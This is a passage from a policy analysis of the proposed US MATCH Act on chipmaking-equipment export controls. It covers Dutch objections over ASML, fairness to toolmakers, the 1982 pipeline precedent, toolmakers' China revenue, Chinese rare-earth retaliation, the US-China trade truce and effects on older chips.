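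Even then, the allies might not face the full controls. ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told members of the Dutch parliament that it was uncertain what the Trump administration would do with the Act, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). All the earlier versions let the administration decide whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones, and a generous reading could satisfy the Act without much change in Dutch policy. The House versions also apply a law that exempts most export control decisions from court review, so Congress could complain about a lenient certification but would find it hard to overturn.

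The White House has suspended one export control, the rule on affiliates of listed companies, as part of its trade truce with China. So allied governments could reasonably hope to negotiate with the administration instead of adopting everything Congress wants.

### Who decides what ASML may sell

Dutch ministers had objected to the MATCH Act for months. In June, two months after the bill was introduced, cabinet members were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss it, and Sjoerdsma came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives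 the government's reasons as sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. A week later the cabinet declared that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026).

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" in December because rules and agreements were already in place. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that other European countries supported Jetten, who argued that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future. The Dutch parliament has also backed ASML.

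The bill's supporters can reply that it gives allies a choice. A country that adopts its own controls keeps its own licensing office, and the United States steps in only if the country refuses. "Other controls and licensing policies" that achieve the same result also qualify, so the Dutch government could choose its own legal method.

Under the June version, American officials would also judge how an ally applies its rules, including its "licensing administration policies or practices". If the Dutch government approved too many scanners for 28 nm fabs, the United States could decide that the Netherlands had materially weakened its controls and impose its own. The text also requires BIS to write directly to the heads of foreign toolmakers, explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. The Dutch government would be issuing licences under permanent American supervision, which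 is hard to reconcile with making its own export policy.

Jetten's claim that the Act is unnecessary is weaker. Current Dutch rules keep EUV machines and the most accurate immersion scanners out of China, but Chinese fabs can make 7 nm chips with the 1980i, and ASML has sold them many of these scanners. The rules are therefore not enough to stop Chinese production of 7 nm AI chips from growing, but the Dutch government has never clearly adopted that aim. Its rules address the national security risks of particular technologies, and it can consider the sale of a scanner for ordinary chips acceptable even if the United States doesn't.

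The Act might affect more than two allied countries. A "supplier country" is any country, other than a country of concern, that produces covered equipment, which includes components. If American officials put scanner optics on the list, Germany would have to adopt the controls too, because Zeiss makes the optics there. Zeiss would then face restrictions on selling parts to Chinese toolmakers, and it would also lose some business whenever ASML sold fewer scanners. Japan would have to consider Gigaphoton's lasers as well as Tokyo Electron's machines.

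EU member states issue export licences and decide what serves their national security, while the EU maintains a common control list. The European Commission proposed closer coordination in January 2024 because it feared that separate national lists would fragment the single market and leave individual countries exposed to outside pressure. A joint European response to the MATCH Act would make it harder for Washington to single out the Netherlands, but it would take longer because the Commission would have to bring together countries that make no chipmaking equipment and have different interests in China.

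### Whether the Act would be fair to toolmakers

American supporters of the bill argue that US companies are the ones being treated unfairly. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says US toolmakers "face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese counterparts". It also argues that Beijing can use front companies to get around controls on named companies, and that countrywide bans would prevent this.

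This complaint is justified for etching, deposition and inspection. Lam and Tokyo Electron sell similar machines, but since 2022 Lam has needed a licence for anything it supplies to an advanced Chinese fab, including repairs, while Tokyo Electron has not. The MATCH Act would end that difference. Its June text bars the government from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

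Lam and Applied Materials, however, don't make lithography scanners, so they lose no orders when ASML sells the 1980i. They may even gain, because a fab that buys a scanner also needs machines for etching, deposition and inspection. ASML would bear almost all the lost sales from a countrywide ban on immersion scanners, with a smaller loss for Nikon. When the House sponsors cut the minimum list, they dropped low-temperature etching machines, which Lam and Tokyo Electron both make, and kept the scanners. That weakened the fairness argument for the countrywide part of the bill, although the argument still holds for sales to SMIC and other covered fabs.

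Even under the same controls, a company that earns a large share of its revenue in China, or sells mostly restricted machines, has more to lose than its competitors. American toolmakers could reply that they have already borne losses from four years of one-sided controls. These arguments don't settle how much China should be allowed to buy, but each government has to defend that decision to its own companies.

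Front companies are a reason for broad bans, whether or not such bans are fair. SwaySure and Pengxinxu bought equipment for years before BIS listed them, and the Dutch and Japanese governments know no more than BIS does about who controls such companies. Both governments could reduce the problem without a full ban by requiring a licence for every immersion scanner and refusing licences for fabs whose ownership is unclear. The Netherlands already has the legal power to do this, but to use it well, Dutch officials would need American intelligence on the buyers and would have to be willing to refuse sales on suspicion.

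### What the 1982 pipeline dispute suggests

The dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline is the best-known case of the United States trying to force allies to follow its export controls. President Reagan lifted the sanctions after five months of European resistance, and gas began to flow through the new pipeline in 1984.

The allied governments protested the US controls and also acted against them. In August 1982 the French government formally ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, to deliver compressors for the pipeline. The US government then cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. Other European companies with pipeline contracts also shipped equipment and received similar penalties. Washington could punish the companies only by damaging American subsidiaries and licensing partners, and the equipment still reached the Soviet Union.

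The Europeans also pointed out that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. The Dutch could make a similar complaint about the H200 AI chip. Washington approved its sale to China in return for a fee, while Congress was asking ASML to stop selling a scanner with a much older basic design. Supporters of the MATCH Act could answer that a chip adds to China's computing power once, whereas a scanner can help make chips for decades. They have also included a measure against selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell in the same defence bill, which makes their position more consistent than the administration's.

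But the comparison with 1982 fails in several ways that favour Washington:

- European manufacturers already had much of the American technology they needed for the pipeline. ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts, including light sources from Cymer in California.
- The 1982 sanctions applied immediately and disrupted contracts that companies had already signed. The MATCH Act would give allies several months to write their own rules, though it would also affect the servicing of machines already delivered.
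- Western European governments wanted the gas, and the pipeline orders meant jobs during a recession. China buys many scanners, but demand from chipmakers elsewhere was also strong in 2026.
- The allies had rejected the pipeline sanctions as a whole. The Netherlands and Japan already restrict many of the same machines as the United States and disagree mainly about how far to go.

The Dutch government also seems unlikely to order ASML to deliver scanners to SMIC, the way France ordered Dresser to deliver compressors. It is more likely to object, negotiate and let ASML decide that it cannot risk breaking US law. ASML would probably comply, so the Act could stop sales where the pipeline sanctions failed to.

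The United States also depends on ASML. Intel, Micron and TSMC's fabs in Arizona need its EUV machines. If BIS punished ASML by cutting off all its American parts, deliveries to those fabs would also stop. BIS could impose fines or restrict only the parts for machines going to China, which would do less damage at home but be a weaker threat. This mutual dependence did not exist in 1982, when American industry could do without European pipeline compressors.

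Another episode from the 1980s turned out better for Washington. A subsidiary of Toshiba sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Congress imposed sanctions on Toshiba. Japan tightened its export controls and increased the penalties for breaking them. But the Japanese government had strong reason to act because the company had broken Japanese law and an existing agreement among the allies. ASML's sales to China, by contrast, have Dutch licences where Dutch law requires them.

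These cases suggest that pressure works best when an ally already accepts the rule and the dispute is about enforcing it. The MATCH Act would pressure allies to change the rule itself. Even if they gave in, they would have good reason to reduce their dependence on American parts and less reason to share what they learned about Chinese buyers.

### Other ways to reach agreement

The January 2023 agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan is the obvious model for a negotiated solution. Each government wrote its own control list, used its own licensing officials and could defend the outcome at home. The Dutch and Japanese controls that followed have kept the most accurate scanners out of Chinese fabs without a serious dispute in the alliance.

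Negotiation was slow, though. The Japanese rules took effect 289 days after the first US equipment controls, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. Counting from the January agreement, Japan still took 177 days and the Netherlands 217. Though willing, both governments would have missed the 150-day deadline in the original House bill. They would have met the 240-day deadline in the June text if they had reached agreement on the first day.

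More time for talks also gives Chinese fabs more time to buy equipment. China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025. At that rate, about 60 would arrive in 240 days, and more if fabs rushed to buy before the ban. Governments could limit this by agreeing on temporary caps at the start of the negotiations. The June text calls for the US government to report on steps against stockpiling if it extends the deadline, but sets no such condition for the initial 240 days.

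Washington could also offer allies incentives to apply the same controls. It already exempts the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries from its newest equipment rules. The Senate bill calls for more positive incentives but doesn't name any. Washington could speed up US licences for the American parts that ASML needs for approved repairs. It could also commit to restricting sales of AI chips, so that allies would not give up business while Nvidia gained it. These incentives would cost less than a trade dispute, but a foreign government would have to trust the next administration to honour them.

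Direct compensation would address the loss more precisely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ban prevents ASML from selling China 40 scanners at €60 million each, a loss of €2.4 billion in orders. If ASML could sell half of them elsewhere and would have made a gross profit of 50% on the rest, its actual loss would be €600 million. Compensating it for the full €2.4 billion would give it four times what it lost. Winning political support would be harder than calculating the loss, since taxpayers would be paying one of Europe's most valuable companies not to sell its products. Joint funding for research or new factories might be easier to justify, and smaller suppliers would need the money more than ASML.

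A permanent organisation could make future controls easier to agree on. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of controlled goods and reviewed requests for exceptions, which any member could block. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement that replaced it lets each member decide on its own licences. Wassenaar also includes Russia and can change its control lists only if every member agrees, so the chip-producing countries cannot rely on it for controls aimed at China.

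A new group could be much smaller and still cover most of the essential machines and optics if it included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. South Korea and Taiwan could add packaging machines and information about customers. Members could agree that if one government refuses a sale, the others will consult it before approving a similar one, as two existing groups already do for nuclear and for chemical and biological exports. That would stop a Chinese fab from taking an order to Tokyo Electron unnoticed after the US government had blocked Lam from filling it. Sharing licence applications would also help members spot a front company that gives different suppliers different accounts of what it plans to make.

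Members of such a group would still have to agree on what the controls are for. A government that mainly wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons may approve scanners for a 28 nm fab, while one that wants to limit China's total supply of AI chips will worry that the scanners could move to a 7 nm line. If every member could veto sales, the strictest government would decide the policy, as the United States often did in CoCom, but if members only had to consult each other, the least strict could still sell. A workable compromise would be to ban sales of a short list of machines, starting with EUV machines and the best immersion scanners, and require consultation on the rest. The hardest decision would be whether to ban the 1980i, because it is a standard machine for ordinary chips but is also good enough for SMIC's AI chips.

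## Costs to suppliers and Chinese retaliation

A ban on selling China the 1980i would cost ASML more than any other toolmaker, but all five toolmakers earn a large part of their income from Chinese fabs. China can also respond to new controls by withholding materials that chipmakers and their suppliers need. Opponents of a broad equipment ban argue that lost sales and retaliation could outweigh its benefits.

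### What the toolmakers earn in China

ASML earned 36% of its revenue in China in 2024, about €10.2 billion. CSIS puts the share at 27% for 2025, which works out to €8.8 billion. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026) gives 33% for 2025, but that seems to be China's share of machine sales alone, without servicing and upgrades. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts China's share by the same measure at 41% in 2024.

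ASML's Chinese sales will probably not fall significantly in 2026 compared with 2025, although the company warned in October 2025 that they would "decline significantly", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). In July ASML (2026) still expected China to provide about 20% of its sales for the year, but the boom in AI chips had greatly increased the total. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts the latest forecast for total sales at €44–45 billion. A fifth of that is about €8.9 billion, so China's share is falling because sales elsewhere are growing.

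The House Select Committee on the CCP published enough data to work out some of the other companies' Chinese revenue for 2024. Lam sold $3.7 billion to companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025, which was 59% of its Chinese revenue and 25% of its worldwide revenue. Lam therefore earned about $6.3 billion in China, or 42% of its worldwide revenue. The same method gives about $5.8 billion for Tokyo Electron. If ASML's Chinese revenue was about $11 billion, that leaves roughly $15 billion of the toolmakers' $38 billion for Applied Materials and KLA together.

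China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from a peak of 45% in early fiscal 2024 to 29% in late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials stock fell over 4% after hours despite Q4 beat*. China still accounted for 43% of Lam Research's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2025, Zacks reports, but that share had fallen to 26% by June 2026 (Lam Research, 2026).

| Toolmaker | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
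|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36%, €10.2 billion | 27%, €8.8 billion | About 20%, €8.9 billion (forecast) |
| Lam Research | 42%, $6.3 billion | 43% in the quarter to September | 26% in the quarter to June |
| Applied Materials | 45% in the quarter to January | 29% in the quarter to October | |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | | |

The annual figures for Lam and Tokyo Electron cover financial years that ended in the first half of 2024.

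### What a scanner and servicing ban would cost ASML

ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion lithography machines in 2026. China bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, but its share of ASML's total revenue has nearly halved since then. If Chinese fabs buy between a third and a half of the 2026 machines, at an assumed €60 million each, a ban on selling them to China would reduce ASML's annual sales by €2.6–3.9 billion.

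ASML's Chinese revenue from servicing, parts and upgrades was roughly €1.2 billion in 2024 and €0.7 billion in 2025. These estimates subtract machine sales from total Chinese revenue, and rounding in the published shares could change either by a few hundred million. If servicing is worth about €1 billion a year, a ban on scanners and servicing would cost ASML €3.6–4.9 billion, or 8–11% of its 2026 sales. A ban that also covered dry lithography machines for SMIC, CXMT and YMTC would cost more, up to €8.9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese business.

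These are large sums, but ASML's total sales are rising by almost €12 billion this year. ASML could also sell some of the scanners elsewhere. Its managers say supply will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Huxiu. ASML plans to increase its immersion capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 170 machines. But on the same assumptions, customers outside China are buying only 65 to 87 in 2026, so they would have to at least double their orders to use all that capacity. Some would also want newer models than the 1980i. ASML would probably replace part of the lost business and expand more slowly.

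The American toolmakers gave lower estimates of their own losses in late 2025. Zacks reports that Lam expected restrictions on certain Chinese customers to cost it $600 million in 2026. Particle.news' *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026* gives about the same figure for Applied Materials in its 2026 financial year. Each amount is less than 3% of the company's annual revenue. If the companies assumed the new affiliates rule would stay in force, the actual losses were probably smaller.

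### Whether lost sales weaken the lead

Toolmakers fund research mainly from current sales. Opponents of broad controls argue that companies that lose their Chinese customers will spend less on developing their next machines, while the Chinese toolmakers that gain those customers will have more to spend. The controls would then narrow the technological lead they are meant to protect.

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, or 14.4% of its sales. If research spending were fixed at that share, losing €3.6–4.9 billion in sales would reduce it by €0.5–0.7 billion, more than the €0.4 billion that ASML added to its research budget in 2025.

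ASML's research spending rose by 9% in 2025, even though its Chinese revenue fell by about €1.4 billion. Its sales elsewhere grew by more than that. ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, nearly twice what it spent on research. If it had lost all its Chinese sales that year, its gross profit would have been about €4.7 billion lower at its average margin. It could still have kept its research budget by returning less to shareholders, though its managers might not have chosen to.

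Much of ASML's research also goes into machines that China cannot buy, including two families of EUV machines that were among its main projects in 2025. Chinese sales help to pay for that work, but ASML would have reason to do it without them, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel want the machines. A ban would discourage research on older scanners more.

The American companies' results support the same conclusion. Lam's quarterly revenue from China fell by about $0.5 billion between the September 2025 and June 2026 quarters, while its quarterly revenue from elsewhere rose by nearly $2 billion. Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that Lam's revenue for the full financial year grew from $18.44 billion to $23.23 billion. Applied Materials' revenue grew by 21% in its 2026 financial year, according to Kwon's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026). The company's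 *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that its research spending rose by 15% over the first nine months of the year.

Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, had told investors that without China "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, had told them that customers who decided against investing in China would invest elsewhere. The committee quotes both as evidence that toolmakers do not need the Chinese market. But the two executives had reason to reassure investors, and their reasoning applies best to fabs that serve world demand. If Beijing pays for a fab to reduce its dependence on imports and that fab cannot get its machines, nobody will necessarily build another one elsewhere.

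*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value when the US government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the study found no sign that they had replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries. The study covers many industries and ends before the AI boom, so it is a better guide to the usual cost of controls than to what toolmakers would lose in 2026.

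A ban on sales to China adopted during a boom would probably still be in force in the next slump, when losing Chinese orders would hurt toolmakers most. China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023, when many chipmakers elsewhere were cutting back. Even in 2025, Chinese orders for DUV machines made up for weak demand from makers of ordinary chips in other countries. If toolmakers lost those orders in a slump, small suppliers without profits like ASML's would be the first to have to cut research.

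The committee proposes to protect toolmakers by keeping Chinese competitors out of other markets. The proposal would bar fabs worldwide from using Chinese machines alongside American or allied ones, and would place US tariffs on Chinese equipment. This would limit Chinese toolmakers' growth, but chipmakers outside China would lose a cheaper source of machines.

ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not regard Chinese lithography companies as a competitive threat. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes him as saying that they have made little progress and lack motivation. Investors seem less certain, since a rumour in July 2026 of a Chinese DUV breakthrough briefly cut the share prices of ASML and other equipment companies by about 7%. If Chinese companies do lack motivation, a complete ban could motivate them. The research argument is a weak reason to avoid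 a scanner ban while toolmakers are short of capacity, but it would be a good reason for governments to support smaller suppliers in a downturn.

### China's countermeasures

Three days after the Dutch government published its first rules on immersion scanners, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. Later Chinese controls also came soon after American ones:

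| American or Dutch measure | Next Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| Dutch scanner rules, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 |
| US controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory, 2 December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December 2024 |
| US tariffs on most countries, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare-earth metals and related magnets, 4 April 2025 |
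| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 |

China's export controls of October 2025, like the US rules on foreign-made goods, would have covered products made abroad. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The ordinary US threshold for controlled content is 25%. China also planned to decide case by case on licences for rare earths used to make chips at 14 nm or below, or the machines that make those chips.

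Chipmakers depend on some of the materials more than others. China refines almost all the world's new gallium, which manufacturers use in radio chips, power electronics and some lasers. Ordinary silicon processors need very little of it. Fabs use small amounts of germanium in the silicon-germanium layers that help form the newest transistors, but much more goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses.

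China's export controls on rare earths threaten toolmakers more directly. The motors that position wafers contain strong magnets made with these metals, and compounds of yttrium, also a rare earth, protect the walls of etching chambers from plasma. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reports that ASML depends on Chinese rare earths for critical components and was likely to be affected by the October controls.

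The recorded disruption has been worse for carmakers than for chipmakers. Gallium and germanium prices outside China rose sharply, but chip production continued. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would reduce US economic output by $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%. After China began requiring export licenses for rare-earth magnets in April 2025, Ford had to close a Chicago plant for about a week. ASML reported record sales after China's October controls, but this offers limited reassurance because companies had stocks and China suspended those controls before most of them took effect.

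China has also investigated or restricted foreign companies in the chip industry. In May 2023, after a security review, it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from Micron. In December 2024, a week after the new US equipment controls, it opened an antitrust case against Nvidia over an acquisition it had approved in 2020. In October 2025 it barred Chinese companies from dealing with TechInsights, the research firm that had found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. The best-known targets sell chips or information, which China can replace more easily than chipmaking machines.

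Toolmakers face more risk from China's rules against complying with foreign law. Regulations that the State Council issued on 7 April 2026 let China take countermeasures when it considers another country's exercise of jurisdiction unlawful and harmful to Chinese interests, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). If the MATCH Act made ASML stop servicing SMIC's scanners, China could use these powers against ASML's Chinese subsidiaries, which include a repair centre in Beijing. But that would put ASML's remaining servicing in China at risk, so China would gain more by threatening such measures than by using them.

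### Export controls in the trade truce

Until 2025, American officials usually said that export controls were a security matter and not open to negotiation. But after talks in London in June 2025, the United States lifted recent restrictions on chip-design software in return for Chinese exports of rare earths. On 30 October, three weeks after China announced its wider rare-earth controls, Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce that covered both tariffs and export controls.

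The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China suspended the October rare-earth controls for a year, as well as its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The White House said China also agreed to issue broader licences for these materials and to end its investigations of American chip companies. The licensing system for the first seven rare earths stayed in place, so China could tighten it again without writing a new rule.

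In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule from 9 November to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in its notice and did not discuss whether Chinese companies are still using subsidiaries to get around the Entity List. It said only that it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as more time for the truce.

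Critics of such bargains point out that China can stop exporting rare earths again whenever it likes, while a machine that a subsidiary of a listed company buys during the suspension of the affiliates rule can make chips for decades. The rule was in force for only six weeks, and by January it will have been suspended for 14 months. The deal also showed Beijing once again that restricting minerals can win relief from American export controls, which gives it a reason to restrict them again in response to the next control. And it makes American requests to allies harder to justify, since Washington traded away a control of its own.

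Defenders of the truce can reply that the United States gave up little. The countrywide controls on equipment, the Entity List and the rules on advanced fabs all remained in force, and BIS could still list a dangerous subsidiary by name. In return, American and allied manufacturers avoided a shortage of materials they need for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. New mines and refineries take years to build, so even a temporary truce is valuable if governments use the time to develop other sources.

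BIS also issued new controls during the truce. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and tightened the foundry due diligence rule. China's foreign ministry said the move went against the two countries' "common understandings" and promised to do what was necessary in response, according to People's Daily. Beijing therefore seems to think the truce rules out new export controls, which Washington does not accept.

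The October exchange is fairly easy to defend, because the United States gave up a six-week-old rule and avoided a serious shortage. Repeated extensions are harder to defend, because each one gives Chinese subsidiaries more time to buy machines, and the benefit shrinks as companies find other suppliers of rare earths. If the MATCH Act becomes law, presidents will have less freedom to offer equipment controls in such deals. That would protect the controls from bargaining but also remove one way of ending a confrontation.

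### Effects on ordinary chips

A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, showed China's control over the supply of cheap chips. BIS had put Nexperia's parent, Wingtech, on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have restricted Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued that rule, the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that the company's technology and production were moving to China.

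In the dispute over Nexperia's ownership, China responded by stopping exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips. These chips are not advanced and often cost a few cents, but car makers could not quickly approve replacements. Within a month of the dispute starting, Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. Beijing agreed to resume the exports after the October talks, according to Free Malaysia Today.

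Equipment controls may have increased this kind of dependence. Chinese companies could not buy the best machines but could buy plenty of others, so they invested heavily in older chips. China bought 36% of the dry lithography machines ASML sold in 2022 and 64% in 2024. The committee says China kept gaining market share in older chips partly because the controls left most of the equipment for making them unrestricted.

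Officials in Washington and Brussels fear that subsidised Chinese fabs will make more older chips than the market needs and sell them cheaply. Competitors elsewhere would then stop investing, leaving car makers and defence companies reliant on China. In December 2025 the US government concluded that China's policies on older chips were unfair, but it set the additional tariff at zero until June 2027. There was little sign of a general glut at SMIC in 2026, when its fabs were almost full and its prices were rising.

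A ban on immersion scanners would limit new Chinese capacity at 28 nm and nearby nodes, but whether that would help depends on how many fabs companies elsewhere build. Take a hypothetical case in which world capacity and demand for these chips are both 100 units. Demand is about to grow by 8 units, while Chinese companies plan to add 10 units of capacity and companies elsewhere plan to add 5. Without a ban, capacity exceeds demand by 7 units and prices fall. If a ban prevents the whole Chinese expansion, the world is 3 units short, and car makers pay more unless fabs elsewhere expand faster.

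A scanner ban doesn't affect simple parts like Nexperia's, which need no immersion lithography. Governments could guard against another stoppage more directly by paying for packaging plants outside China or requiring car makers to hold larger stocks. Car makers could also approve second suppliers in advance, which would cost them far less than a halted production line.
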